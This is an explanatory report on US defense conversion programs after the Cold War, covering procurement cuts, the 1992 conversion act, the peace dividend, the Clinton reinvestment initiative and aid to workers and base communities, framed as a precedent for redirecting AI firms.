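# US Defense Conversion after the Cold War: Programs, Results and Implications for Redirecting AI Firms

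## What was defense conversion, and what had to be converted?

Defense conversion is the movement of people, plants, technology or firms from military to civilian production. The United States has faced it after every large war, but the term is mostly associated with the 1990s. The Pentagon was buying far fewer weapons after the Cold War, and Congress and the Clinton administration funded programs to help defense firms, their workers and the surrounding towns find other business. These firms had lost much of the demand for their products because of political decisions, not because the products were faulty. AI companies would be in a comparable position if an international agreement restricted the development of the most capable models.

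People who argued about conversion often meant different things by it. Schmidt (1993), in *The Technology Reinvestment Project*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, found three uses of the term. Some members of Congress meant requiring contractors to plan for civilian work, so that the people in their plants would be less exposed when military orders fell. Others meant the whole economy's adjustment to smaller military budgets, wherever the workers and machines ended up. The term could also mean having the Pentagon buy commercial products and follow commercial practice wherever it could.

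### One helicopter plant, several meanings

Boeing Vertol, a helicopter maker in Philadelphia, shows how much these meanings differ. It employed 13,000 people at the height of the Vietnam War, but its later venture into mass transit employed only 550, according to *Converting the Cold War Economy* (Markusen and Hill, 1992), which argues for an active conversion policy. Anyone who wanted the plant itself converted would be disappointed by those 550 jobs, about 4 percent of the wartime workforce. An economist interested in the wider adjustment would ask what happened to the other workers, and might be satisfied if most of them had found decent work elsewhere in the city. A Pentagon official who wanted commercial and military production merged would ask whether helicopters and transit cars could share engineers, machine tools and suppliers, and would not want the helicopter work to stop.

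Diversification is different from conversion. If Boeing had bought a furniture company, it would have added civilian business and reduced its defense dependence, the share of its sales that came from military customers, without changing anything on the helicopter line. Markusen and Hill describe this happening on a large scale in the 1980s, when contractors used profits from the Reagan buildup to buy firms in unrelated fields. The big contractors came to look less dependent on the Pentagon, but their defense sales had grown, and more workers stood to lose their jobs in a cutback than at any time in decades. Even a firm that develops its own civilian product may leave its old workforce behind. Frisby, a Long Island defense company that Markusen and Hill count as a success, put its new civilian plant in the Southeast.

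*Next steps in business conversion* (Pages, 1994), written for a business group concerned with national security, distinguishes two kinds of conversion. In "internal" conversion, a defense company remakes itself with its existing staff and equipment. In "external" conversion, the people and technologies it releases are put to use elsewhere. Pages thought Washington had backed internal conversion too exclusively, because even when it succeeds, it rarely saves every job.

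The broadest definition comes from the government's own inquiry, the Defense Conversion Commission. Its report, *Adjusting to the Drawdown* (1992), defines conversion as the process by which people, skills, technology, equipment and facilities in defense shift into "alternative economic applications". A companion volume, Alison and Almquist's *Analysis of Defense Conversion Legislation* (1993), added that these applications could include continued production for defense markets. By this definition, a missile engineer who moves to a radar project has been through conversion. Claims that conversion succeeded or failed are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition is being used.

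The hope of merging military and civilian production rested on dual-use technology, which has applications in both. The Commission extended the idea to processes and finished products. Imaging sensors, for example, are used in both surveillance systems and video cameras. Both sectors also use soldering, although a military soldering standard can push a firm into running separate production lines. Among finished products, the Air Force's KC-10A tanker is a modified DC-10 airliner. The Commission conceded that, at the generic level, most of the important technologies of the day were dual-use.

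### The fall in orders and jobs

The heaviest cuts fell on procurement, the part of the Pentagon's budget that buys weapons and equipment, almost all of it from private firms. Procurement budget authority fell by over 70 percent after inflation between fiscal 1985 and fiscal 1996, according to *Defense Sector* (1995), a briefing by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Procurement shrank about twice as fast as the Pentagon's budget as a whole.

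Budget authority is the new funding Congress grants in a year, while outlays are the money spent, which follows with a lag. This difference explains some of the confusion in the debates of the time. The Defense Conversion Commission expected procurement to fall by only 46 percent between 1987 and 1997, but it counted outlays, started from a later year and used President Bush's budget plan of January 1992, which predated the Clinton cuts. Because of the lag, factories could also keep cutting jobs after the budget stopped falling, as GAO warned in 1995.

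Private defense-related employment fell 40.1 percent, from 3,544,000 in 1987 to 2,123,000 in 1996, according to *Employment related to defense spending, 1977-96, and projected 2002 and 2006* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The count includes suppliers as well as the firms that sold directly to the military. BLS projected a further fall to about 1.4 million by 2006. Even after nine years of losses, the industry employed more people in 1996 than the 1,652,000 it had employed in 1977, during the trough after Vietnam, which gives some idea of how much of the workforce the Reagan buildup had added.

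GAO's *Defense Downsizing* (1995) describes the effect on six business units that worked mainly on defense, at General Dynamics, General Motors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, McDonnell Douglas and United Technologies. By 1993, their sales had fallen 21 to 54 percent from their 1980s peaks, their employment 30 to 76 percent, and their capital spending 80 percent on average. They also cut their combined spending on bid preparation and research they chose and managed themselves by 31 to 71 percent, although Congress had loosened reimbursement rules to keep that research going.

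The units cut floor space more slowly than jobs. Three of them had records back to 1976, the low point after Vietnam, and all three forecast fewer employees than in that year but 15 to 65 percent more floor space. GAO acknowledged that six units cannot represent the industry, and it did not check the figures the firms supplied. Still, the pattern matters for plant-level conversion because, when the main federal programs began in 1993, many of the workers a conversion plan might have kept had already left, while much of the space remained.

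### Was it worse than Vietnam?

The drawdown was about as deep as the one after Vietnam but somewhat slower. According to GAO, defense expenditures fell 35 percent over the 8 years from 1968 to 1976 and 37 percent over the 10 years from 1989 to 1999, though figures for the last few years of the later period were projections.

In December 1992 the Defense Conversion Commission went further, calling the drawdown the "mildest and most gradual of the past half-century". It relied on the Bush plan, which implied a fall in national defense outlays of about 27 percent between 1989 and 1997. After Clinton's additional cuts, the drawdown was still gradual but no longer the mildest in dollars, though as a share of GDP the decline was still the smaller one.

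GAO reported that contractors regarded this drawdown as permanent, whereas earlier ones had been cyclical. It did not give their reasons, but the collapse of the Soviet Union is a likely one. The Soviet Union had outlasted the Korean and Vietnam wars, so after each war a contractor could lay off staff, keep its plants and expect orders to return, as they did in the 1980s. By 1992 the Soviet Union was gone. The Commission described a widespread belief that the country had reordered its defense priorities for the long term, and Pages pointed to the lack of major threats on the horizon.

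However, the Pentagon projected in 1995 that procurement budget authority would rise 47 percent after inflation from 1996 to 2001, according to GAO. Because procurement had fallen 70 percent, that increase would still leave it at less than half its 1985 level. Markusen and Hill predicted in 1992 that without substantial government help, the industry would mothball plants and wait for another boom, as it had in the late 1980s.

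A contractor that believed the cuts were permanent could still choose to stay in defense. The Commission found firms concentrating on their core defense work through mergers and sales of weaker units, seeking export orders, or diversifying. General Dynamics had sold its missile business to Hughes and agreed to sell its tactical aircraft business to Lockheed. For the buyers, a smaller defense market with fewer competitors could still be attractive.

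### The alternative-use bills

Compulsory planning had a precedent in the Second World War, when the War Production Board required military contractors to prepare for the end of the war. Markusen and Hill partly credit this planning, which began as early as 1943, for the smooth transition that followed. They write that after the Korean War, Pentagon officials came to see contractors' civilian work as a possible distraction from military orders, and official interest in convertibility faded.

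In the late 1970s and the 1980s, some members of Congress tried to revive conversion planning with bills that would have required contractors to draw up alternative-use plans, but none became law. Supporters envisioned a committee of managers, employees and local residents at each plant to work out what else it could make. Markusen and Hill wanted to make such planning a condition of receiving military contracts. They reasoned that laid-off engineers and machinists had more trouble finding new jobs because defense plants were often isolated from civilian industry, and that help given before the layoffs would prevent some of the unemployment.

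Local coalitions tried the idea without a federal law behind them. At the Quincy shipyard near Boston, a Unisys computer plant in St. Paul and several other sites, workers, union officials and community groups, sometimes joined by middle managers, looked for new products and pressed senior management to invest in them. Markusen and Hill, who sympathized with these campaigns, acknowledge that none did as well as its backers had hoped. They blame too little help with marketing and finance, too little warning of closures, and skeptical or hostile managers. That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests a weakness in the bills, because a company required by law to write a plan would still need managers willing to carry it out and customers for the new products. Entering a new market is risky even for experienced commercial firms. One successful, well-diversified corporation told the Defense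 Conversion Commission that about 60 percent of its newly developed products failed.

When defense outlays began to fall in 1989, Congress took up conversion seriously again. By Markusen and Hill's account, resistance from the Pentagon and contractors killed the stronger proposals. The measure that survived in 1990 provided $200 million to deal with the aftermath of cuts, with $150 million for retraining workers and $50 million for helping communities plan. The money moved slowly through the Defense Department. By March 1992 the department had released $50 million of the retraining funds, and only $6 million had reached state programs as awards. Four larger conversion bills were then in committee. All called for a Cabinet-level coordinating office, and two provided for alternative-use committees.

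### The Commission and the 1992 Act

The Defense Department set up the Defense Conversion Commission in April 1992, under that year's defense appropriations act. The seven-member commission, chaired by David Berteau, held hearings from Groton, Connecticut, to Long Beach, California, and reported on December 31.

The Commission found that the problem was modest nationally but severe in some places. As many as 960,000 private-sector jobs could be lost between 1991 and 1997. But the Commission also ran simulations comparing the planned cuts with a defense budget frozen at its 1992 level. Under the cuts, annual GDP growth was only 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points lower for a few years, and unemployment in 1995 was up to half a percentage point higher. How easily people found new work would depend on growth elsewhere in the economy. Technology programs, which Congress favored, would probably do little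 in the short run, since some companies told the Commission that a new technology could take a decade or longer to reach the market.

The Commission's main recommendation was to merge commercial and military production, starting by changing the Pentagon's rules. Special accounting, military specifications, audits and government claims to technical data all made it harder for a defense firm to sell to anyone else. For example, if a contractor used spare floor space to develop a commercial product, auditors could assign part of the plant's overhead to that project and reduce what the Pentagon paid, well before the product had earned anything. The Commission proposed a grace period of up to two years before overhead was reassigned, open only to companies or units that had drawn at least half their 1992 revenue from defense. It also recommended making commercial specifications the default in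 military purchasing and creating a single authority over conversion in the Executive Office of the President.

The Commission and the advocates of conversion disagreed about whether the government should create new markets for defense firms. Markusen and Hill argued that these firms had developed around guaranteed government purchases and would need new public markets to replace them, in fields such as clean energy and mass transit. Economists call this demand pull, which means creating buyers for a product rather than subsidizing its development. The Commission answered that the drawdown was too small to justify large new federal programs as compensation, and that Congress should judge high-speed trains or environmental cleanup on their own merits. Its national figures support that answer on total employment, but they are less informative about a shipyard town in Maine, or about whether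 a particular contractor could find a civilian customer.

Without waiting for the Commission, Congress passed the Defense Conversion, Reinvestment, and Transition Assistance Act of 1992 that autumn, over the Bush administration's objections, as Pages notes. The Act was one division of the annual defense authorization law, so the president could not veto it without vetoing the whole law. Some Republicans had helped to shape it. Alison and Almquist trace its contents to a House Democratic task force and to separate Democratic and Republican task forces in the Senate. The House bill contained $1 billion for conversion and the Senate bill $1.2 billion. Negotiators kept nearly everything in both and agreed on $1.512 billion: $686 million for assistance to personnel, $132 million for communities and $694 million for industry and technology.

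The Defense Conversion Commission criticized many of these programs for lacking clear objectives or any way to measure results. One would have spent $65 million to place perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people as teachers and teacher's aides. The companion appropriations act also counted more than $300 million in existing high-technology programs as conversion, though nobody had previously connected them with it.

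Congress put much of the conversion money in the Pentagon's budget mainly because a 1990 law set separate ceilings for defense and domestic spending. For 1993, there was ample room under the defense ceiling and almost none under the domestic one. The Pentagon's slow handling of the 1990 money had already angered conversion advocates. The Commission urged that many of the programs move to other agencies.

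The Act's list of funded programs includes retraining, early retirement, community grants and shared-cost research on dual-use technology, but it does not include a requirement that contractors prepare alternative-use plans. Eight of its technology programs became the Technology Reinvestment Project, which President Clinton made part of his five-year Defense Reinvestment and Conversion Initiative in March 1993.

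## Where did the peace dividend go?

Most of the savings from lower military spending after the Cold War went to reducing the federal deficit. A few percent went to programs for defense firms, workers and towns. The exact share depends on the level of military spending one assumes would otherwise have continued.

### Measuring the savings

One possible baseline is defense's share of GDP at the height of the Reagan buildup. According to GAO, that share fell from 6.5 percent in fiscal 1986 and 1987 to an estimated 4.1 percent in fiscal 1995. GDP in 1995 was about $7.1 trillion, so the 2.4-point drop was worth about $170 billion a year.

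Another baseline is military spending in its peak year, 1989, when outlays were $354.1 billion in 1995 dollars. GAO reported a projection of $260.2 billion for 1995. By this measure the dividend was about $94 billion a year.

The first figure is much larger because it assumes that defense would have kept its share of a growing economy. In 1995 dollars, 6.5 percent of GDP was about $377 billion in 1987 and would have been about $462 billion in 1995. Roughly half of the $170 billion is therefore an increase that the Pentagon never received. The two calculations also do not match exactly because GAO used budget authority in one report and outlays in the other. The fall in outlays is more relevant to a contractor that had lost orders.

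The Defense Reinvestment and Conversion Initiative was small by either measure of the peace dividend. GAO put its cost at $24.1 billion over five years, an average of $4.8 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of the larger dividend and 5 percent of the smaller one. Some of the money went to existing programs, so the new spending was even smaller.

The dividend disappears when measured from an earlier base year. Outlays in 1995 were still about 4 percent higher than in 1980, the year before the Reagan buildup, and 13 percent higher than in 1976. Ann Markusen, who had argued for an active conversion policy in 1992, wrote in The American Prospect in 1997 that military spending in the 1990s was running at about 85 percent of its Cold War average, and asked why the country had failed to demobilize. She praised a proposal by two Brookings Institution analysts to rely more on joint action with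 allies, which she said would save about $100 billion a year. If the analysts were right about what the country needed for its defense, the government missed much of the dividend it could have had.

Estimates made before the Clinton cuts varied for the same reason. *The Impact of the Current Defense Build-down* (Lowenstein and Peach, 1992), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared outlays in 1987 with those expected in 1997. It estimated an annual dividend of $80 billion under President Bush's plan and $107 billion under a plan for deeper cuts, both in 1987 dollars. Those amounts were not far below the $114 billion saved after Vietnam and the $116 billion saved after Korea. But because the economy had grown so much, the new dividend was only about 3 percent of GDP, compared with 5.9 percent after Vietnam and 10.5 percent after Korea. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported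 that the true savings might be no more than $10 billion to $20 billion a year, but it counted only reductions still to come.

### The budget caps and the deficit

Concern about the deficit was driving defense cuts before the Cold War ended. Lowenstein and Peach trace the start of the cuts to the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, a deficit-control law. In 1992, the federal deficit was still nearly 5 percent of GDP. Even if Congress had used the whole dividend to reduce it, a large deficit would have remained.

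The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set separate ceilings for defense and domestic spending. This "fire wall" limited how Congress could use the savings. If Congress canceled a bomber, it could spend the money on another defense program, but not on a railway if domestic programs had already reached their cap. Any money left unspent reduced federal borrowing.

The fire wall was due to end with the fiscal 1994 budget, which would allow defense savings to pay for domestic programs. But Lowenstein and Peach pointed out that the limits on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress approves each year, were tightening at the same time. Congress would need some of the savings just to stay within those limits.

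The federal budget was in surplus from fiscal 1998 to 2001, and several writers gave the defense cuts most of the credit. *How Budget Revolution Was Lost*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, attributed almost all of the fall in the deficit to lower military spending. Its evidence was that Pentagon spending had fallen by $100 billion and 3 percentage points of GDP since its peak under Reagan, almost exactly as much as the deficit had. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, also argued that the surplus owed more to the peace dividend than to the Clinton administration's policies.

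Defense cuts made up most of the fall in federal spending as a share of GDP in the 1990s, but they can directly account for less than half of the improvement in the deficit. According to Henderson, in *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s*, federal spending fell from 21.9 to 18.2 percent of GDP over the decade, and defense accounted for 61.2 percent of that fall. Defense spending fell by 2.2 points, from 5.2 percent of GDP in 1990 to 3.0 percent in 2000, while the deficit went from nearly 5 percent of GDP in 1992 to zero by 1998. The rest of the improvement had to come from higher revenue or from restraint in other parts of the budget.

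### Did 80 percent of the savings go to the deficit?

The most specific claim about the dividend is that 80 percent of $81 billion in defense savings between 1993 and 1997 went to reduce the deficit. It comes from a Foreign Policy In Focus brief by Greg Bischak, an economist with the National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament, which favored conversion.

Bischak counted $16.5 billion of spending on "broadly construed" conversion programs. He assigned the remaining $64.5 billion, or 80 percent of the $81 billion in savings, to deficit reduction. He did not say what baseline he used for the $81 billion, which averages only about $16 billion a year over five years. Measured against 1989 outlays, the savings in 1995 alone were $94 billion. His baseline may have been spending just before Clinton took office, or an earlier budget plan.

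The percentage depends a good deal on the baseline year. Measured from 1989, the savings in 1994 and 1995 totaled more than $170 billion. The conversion programs Bischak counted cost an average of $3.3 billion a year, or about 3.5 percent of the 1995 savings. On that baseline, more than 95 percent of the dividend went to other uses.

The remainder may not all have reduced the deficit, because domestic spending was also rising. By the Cato Institute's count, it rose by $155 billion in the three years before Republicans took control of Congress and by another $183 billion in their first three budgets. Without the defense cuts, Congress might have borrowed more, but it might also have raised taxes or held back some of that domestic spending. Bischak's figure is a reasonable guide to how little money went to conversion, but weaker evidence of where the rest went.

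### Lower interest rates or public investment?

Most of the analysts and lawmakers whose views appeared in the Los Angeles Times in 1991 agreed that reducing the deficit should be a high priority. When the government borrows less, it competes less with firms and households for savings, so interest rates should fall and make it cheaper to build a factory or buy a house. They disagreed about other uses of the money. Charles Schultze, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, thought much of the dividend could go to neglected infrastructure such as airports, ports and mass transit. The Economic Policy Institute wanted to move resources from the military into civilian investment and to revise the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings budget formulas to give priority to economic growth.

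The case for deficit reduction fits the view that conversion is an adjustment by the whole economy. Goldman and Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, argued that governments should worry less about what a weapons plant could make next and more about maintaining demand across the economy. They listed five tools: tax cuts, lower interest rates, purchases of nondefense goods, help for displaced workers and industries, and export promotion. With enough growth, a missile engineer could find work at a new company even if the old plant closed.

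Using the savings to cut the deficit risked weakening the economy, however, because defense orders were already falling and a tighter budget could reduce demand further. The *Summary and Findings* of *After the Cold War* (1992), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes two earlier examples. After the Korean War, the government cut spending by 10 percent between 1954 and 1957 while its revenue rose. It ran surpluses in 1956 and 1957, and a recession followed in 1958. During the Vietnam drawdown, the Nixon administration dropped President Johnson's plan for a modest tax cut and more public spending. A $25 billion deficit in 1968 became a $3 billion surplus in 1969, and the economy soon went into recession. OTA warned that the large deficits of the early 1990s left less room to offset the new cuts with tax relief or other spending.

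The economy nevertheless grew strongly in the years that followed. Employment outside defense rose from 106.5 million in 1987 to 119.5 million in 1995, according to GAO. This suggests that many displaced defense workers could find jobs elsewhere, but it does not prove that deficit reduction caused the growth.

Critics of deficit reduction also worried about who benefited. Lower interest rates help borrowers everywhere, but the losses from defense cuts fell heavily on certain places. OTA estimated that about 160 of the country's 3,137 counties were highly dependent on defense. Cheaper credit would not necessarily bring new employers to those counties.

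It would not give a defense contractor a new customer either. In his brief for Foreign Policy In Focus, Bischak argued that contractors "follow the money" and that conversion had stalled because budgets for civilian public investment were shrinking. The Clinton administration had promised to raise the civilian share of federally funded research and development to 50 percent by 1998, partly to replace the military's role in supporting new technology. Bischak wanted to go much further and invest the savings from additional defense cuts, dollar for dollar, in areas such as transportation, water systems and environmental cleanup. His later article, *Demobilization from the Cold War 1990-1998* (Bischak 1999), treated the use of the savings as one of the main influences on how far the defense economy converted.

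This argument, like Markusen and Hill's case for demand pull, is strongest for firms that were used to selling to a single government buyer. But new public investment would have needed the same money as deficit reduction.

### What the cuts did to growth

The defense cuts appear to have had a small short-run effect on the national economy. Lowenstein and Peach used an econometric model to simulate the economy with defense outlays held at their level in the third quarter of 1987. They assumed that the government would have borrowed to pay for the extra spending and that the money supply would have been the same. In the second quarter of 1992, actual GDP was half a percent below the simulated level. The economy was then about 5 percent below its potential, so the cuts explained about a tenth of the shortfall. Gulf War spending had slightly supported the economy during the recession of 1990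 and 1991.

Lowenstein and Peach expected a long-run benefit as people and capital moved to more productive uses, but their simulation stopped too early to capture it. Ward and Davis, in *Sizing up the Peace Dividend*, tried to estimate that benefit from the relationship between military spending and growth from 1948 to 1990. They found that military spending was a significant drag on the economy. Their simulations of Democratic and Republican plans for defense cuts implied that output would rise by 2.5 to 4.5 percent between 1993 and 1996. The economic growth of those years does not confirm these forecasts, because it could have had many other causes.

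Another set of simulations, in *Military Spending Cuts and the Global Economy*, produced less favorable medium-term results. It projected lower economic activity because private firms could not automatically absorb all the resources the defense industry released. However, it found that short-run gains were possible if governments announced the cuts credibly.

More recent research has looked at who gained from military spending as well as total output. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026), in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, studied changes in military purchasing across states and firms. A state might win contracts because its industries are already doing well, so they tried to isolate changes in purchasing that did not result from local economic conditions. They found that military purchasing increased manufacturing employment and reduced inequality. They estimate that the decline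 in defense production from the 1950s to the 1990s explains about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment and nearly a tenth of the rise in the top 10 percent's share of income.

Those estimates suggest that factory workers could suffer large losses even when the effect on GDP is modest. But they also cover the drawdowns after Korea and Vietnam, so they do not show how much of the losses came from the cuts after 1989.

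Local governments also had to adjust, especially near military bases. In *Local Fiscal Adjustments from Depopulation*, Komarek and Wagner used the roughly 40 percent cut in military personnel between the late 1980s and 2000 to study how population loss affects local budgets. Across local labor markets, inflation-adjusted revenue and spending per remaining resident did not change, although their composition did.

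Economists still disagree about how military spending affects growth. BICC's *A Good Investment in Sustainable Development* (2025), a review of 140 studies published between 2010 and 2024, concludes that higher military spending often harms growth and increases public debt. A recent report from the Kiel Institute, a German economics research center, finds that military buildups can expand the economy, particularly when unemployment is high, but that few estimates of this effect are large enough for the spending to pay for itself. If cuts have the opposite effect, they should do the most short-run harm when unemployment is high, but still save the government money.

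Military spending was flat from 1993 to 1999 and then began to rise again, according to a reference entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. GAO's 1995 inflation-adjusted projections showed it still falling during those years, but also put the low point in 1999, at $223.8 billion. Defense spending was still only 3.0 percent of GDP in 2000, less than half its share in 1987.

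## What did the Defense Reinvestment and Conversion Initiative pay for?

The Initiative was mainly a technology program. According to Schmidt, the plan for fiscal years 1993 to 1997 totaled $19.3 billion. The Pentagon's dual-use programs, including TRP, would receive $4.5 billion, and technology programs at other agencies, such as NASA's civil aviation research, would receive $9.5 billion. The remaining $5.3 billion was for defense workers, military personnel and communities.

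President Clinton announced the plan on March 11, 1993, at a Westinghouse electronics plant near Baltimore. In *Remarks to Westinghouse Employees in Linthicum, Maryland* (1993), he presented the plant as a model for the country. Nondefense work had grown from 16 percent of its business in 1986 to 27 percent, and he expected it to reach half by 1995. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy Assistant to the President for Economic Policy* (1993) that morning, a reporter asked why Westinghouse was a success story if it had laid off 4,500 workers. Gene Sperling, who led the briefing, blamed the recession in part and said the company had found civilian uses for its scientific talent. A colleague thought Westinghouse had some funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but that was not a conversion program. Westinghouse showed that a contractor could diversify, but it had started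 well before the Initiative.

Much of the money was planned for the later years. Funding for technology at the other agencies would rise from $47 million in 1993 to $3.2 billion in 1997, with 87 percent of the total coming in the last three years. Most of this funding therefore depended on future budgets and would arrive after many of the layoffs.

### What the White House counted

The $19.3 billion included a lot of money that was not reserved for people or firms leaving defense work. Sperling told reporters that the White House counted half of a technology program's budget as conversion if the program would substantially benefit defense companies. A $200 million program would therefore add $100 million to the total, whether or not a defense contractor received any of the money.

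The rule did not cover every program. Schmidt notes that the administration counted half the budget of programs offering "some conversion opportunities", such as Commerce Department work on information highways. It counted the whole budget of programs it thought offered direct opportunities, including the Energy Department's partnerships with industry. Schmidt thought it was unclear how much defense firms and their former employees would benefit.

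Worker training followed a similar rule. The administration was planning a $2 billion-a-year program for people who had lost their jobs for any reason. It estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the money would help people affected by defense cuts, so it counted $300 million to $400 million a year toward the Initiative. Sperling called the estimates conservative but admitted there was "no exact science" to them.

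The White House also relabeled programs that the Pentagon was already running. GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994) compared the president's list of conversion programs for fiscal 1993 with the lists in the authorization and appropriations acts. Clinton had added 12 programs that already had funding and that Congress had not counted as conversion. They made up $520 million, or 31 percent, of the $1.67 billion in Pentagon-funded programs on his list. The largest, at $152 million, was for high-definition displays. Another, at $50 million, was the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a military program in high schools.

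GAO reported in 1995 that the administration had continued to relabel existing programs as conversion after the announcement, adding some such as SEMATECH, a consortium of semiconductor companies. Clinton's list for 1993 had counted $92 million of the small-business research program, but the program's manager later told GAO that its entire budget, about $365 million, should count.

The Initiative left out most of the federal help available to people who had lost defense jobs. The Logistics Management Institute, a research organization that advised the government, identified 116 other federal and state programs that could ease the drawdown, including unemployment insurance and the education benefits of the GI Bill. These programs cost more than $20 billion in fiscal 1993, although most of that money went to people with no connection to the drawdown.

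### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the Initiative range from $16.5 billion to $24.1 billion. Some are plans made at different dates, and the lowest is a later count of what Congress funded.

Sources give the total for the March 1993 plan as $19.3 billion, $19.5 billion or $19.6 billion. Sperling gave $19.5 billion on the day of the announcement, and CBO gave $19.3 billion in July. The difference probably comes from the first year's technology funding. Clinton had promised $300 million for nondefense technology in 1993, but CBO's table lists only $47 million. Some of the first-year money was to come from a stimulus package that Congress had not yet passed.

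Two GAO reports give different origins for the next figure, $21.6 billion. GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994), a June report with the same title as the January one, describes it as a February 1994 estimate by the Office of Management and Budget and gives $19.6 billion as the original total. GAO's 1995 report calls $21.6 billion the original estimate. The June 1994 account is more likely to be right because it matches what Sperling told reporters and what CBO published a few months later.

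The Pentagon's share rose from 42 percent of the $19.6 billion to 59 percent of the $21.6 billion, a gain of about $4.5 billion, while the rest fell by about $2.5 billion. By February 1995, the estimate had reached $24.1 billion, with $16.7 billion for technology and $7.4 billion for workers and communities. The programs the administration had added to the list account for at least part of that increase.

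The $16.5 billion figure comes from Bischak, whose estimate of the peace dividend's uses relied on it. Powers and Markusen (1999), in *A Just Transition?*, a study of displaced defense workers for the Economic Policy Institute, reproduce his year-by-year figures. These subtract rescissions, which are funds that Congress first approved and then canceled. Grouping them under CBO's headings shows how the money shifted:

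| Billions of dollars, fiscal 1993–97 | Plan of March 1993 | Funding after rescissions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, military personnel and communities | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Pentagon dual-use technology | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Technology at other agencies | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Total | 19.3 | 16.5 |

The comparison is rough because the two lists do not contain exactly the same programs. Still, the civilian agencies received about half the technology money in the plan, while the Pentagon received more than planned.

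The final count differs from the plans partly because it uses records instead of forecasts. The White House's 1993 plan included $1.5 billion for retraining displaced defense workers through the Labor Department from 1994 to 1997. Bischak counted only $84 million for those years, because grants from the department's national reserve account suggested that about $20 million a year was reaching these workers. His figure may be too low, since it probably leaves out defense workers who enrolled in ordinary state programs. But the gap is so large that the White House's estimate was almost certainly too high.

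### How quickly the money moved

Congress approved the first year's money in October 1992, but the Pentagon did not begin distributing it until the day of Clinton's announcement. GAO attributed the delay to the Bush administration's opposition, the change of administrations and the time it took to set up new programs.

By the end of July 1993, ten months into the fiscal year, the Pentagon had committed or obligated $1.1 billion. (An agency obligates money when it takes on a legal duty to pay, for example by signing a contract.) Of the 52 programs that Congress or the president had labeled as conversion, 20 had committed or obligated little or no money, a total of $12 million. These included most of the new dual-use technology programs, which were still choosing their projects.

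About half of the $1.1 billion was for a single program, which paid the Pentagon's civilian employees to leave and extended their health benefits. Congress had appropriated only $72 million for it. According to GAO's June 1994 report, the program's total for fiscal 1993 was $465 million, and the Pentagon took the rest from other parts of its budget. Most of the other early obligations were in programs that had begun before 1993.

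Spending then sped up. By the spring of 1994, the Pentagon had committed or obligated $2.7 billion of the $3.2 billion available for fiscal 1993, and $1.9 billion of the $2.9 billion for fiscal 1994. The program to place former service members and others as teachers committed only $2 million of its $65 million for 1993 that year, and the other $63 million in 1994.

These totals exaggerate the improvement somewhat because they cover more programs than the January report did, including the entire small-business research budget. GAO also did not verify the spending figures that agencies gave it. Even so, the new programs were clearly under way by 1994. However, obligated money had been promised but not necessarily spent, and a former soldier with a place in a teaching program might still be a long way from starting to teach.

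### Soldiers and contractors' employees

People who had worked directly for the military received far more help than people who had worked for its contractors. According to Powers and Markusen, about $3.4 billion of the Initiative went to military personnel and civilian Pentagon employees, and $159 million went to retraining displaced workers from private firms. White House officials expected the defense cuts to affect roughly a million people in each group. That works out to about $3,400 for each military or Pentagon employee and $160 for each private-sector worker.

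The comparison leaves out some help for private-sector workers. The Labor Department also had the $150 million for retraining that Congress approved in 1990, and had obligated $128 million of it by 1994, according to GAO. Adding the $150 million would nearly double the private-sector total, but that total would still be less than a tenth of the $3.4 billion. The Energy Department, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, spent another $445 million on its affected workers and communities.

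Besides training, the money for military and Pentagon employees paid for severance, early retirement and temporary health insurance, and it helped some people move or sell a house. Employers who hired displaced veterans could receive up to $10,000 toward the veterans' wages during on-the-job training. Service members who left after 15 years and joined a police force could earn a year of credit toward military retirement for each year they served there.

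The government had stronger obligations to its own employees, and GAO noted that some of the separation benefits were mandatory. Contractors' employees could expect severance only from their employers. The administration had planned to help them through the Labor Department's general program, partly to avoid separate training schemes for every kind of job loss. That was a reasonable aim, but it left no money set aside for defense workers when the general program reached fewer of them than expected.

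Pentagon employees did not always get good service either. In August 1993, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed an older program that helped displaced military and civilian personnel find jobs. Services varied by location and sometimes duplicated each other, and the Pentagon had no way of measuring whether they worked. How displaced workers from private firms fared depended on much more than this program.

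### Aid to communities

Communities received help in two stages. The Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment paid for a plan, and then the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration helped carry it out with grants and loan funds. The money went to state and local governments, which could use it to repair infrastructure, lend to local businesses or finance an employee buyout.

Powers and Markusen's table lists $272 million for the planning office and $435 million for the Commerce programs over the five years. The planning office figure may be too high, because it includes $80 million for 1993, and GAO recorded an appropriation of only $29 million for the office that year.

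Most of the community aid went to places losing military bases. The first three rounds of closures, in 1988, 1991 and 1993, reduced the number of major domestic bases from 495 to 425. Base towns had an advantage over factory towns because a closure usually took three to five years, which left time to plan. They also gained land and buildings they could reuse.

In his brief for Foreign Policy In Focus, Bischak called base conversion one of the success stories of the period and cited the rapid change of Chanute Air Force Base in Illinois into a municipal airport. Chanute shows that a base can be reused quickly, but it is weak evidence that the local economy recovered, because Bischak did not say how many civilian jobs the airport brought or how many the base had supported.

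Closed bases often could not be reused until they had been cleaned up. At some bases, environmental and business groups agreed to separate clean land from contaminated land so that development could begin on part of the site. Bischak estimated that cleanup for the first three rounds of closures was underfunded by $1 billion, more than the two community programs spent in five years.

The evidence on jobs is better for Groton, Connecticut, where General Dynamics' Electric Boat shipyard built submarines. The yard's production workforce fell from more than 8,000 in 1989 to fewer than 2,000. The Office of Economic Adjustment paid for a series of studies, and the Economic Development Administration gave several million dollars in grants. According to an evaluation that Powers and Markusen quote, the result was some minor infrastructure improvements and a new regional authority to attract employers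 and encourage new businesses. The planners increasingly concentrated on health care and tourism, and the largest employer of former shipyard workers was a nearby casino.

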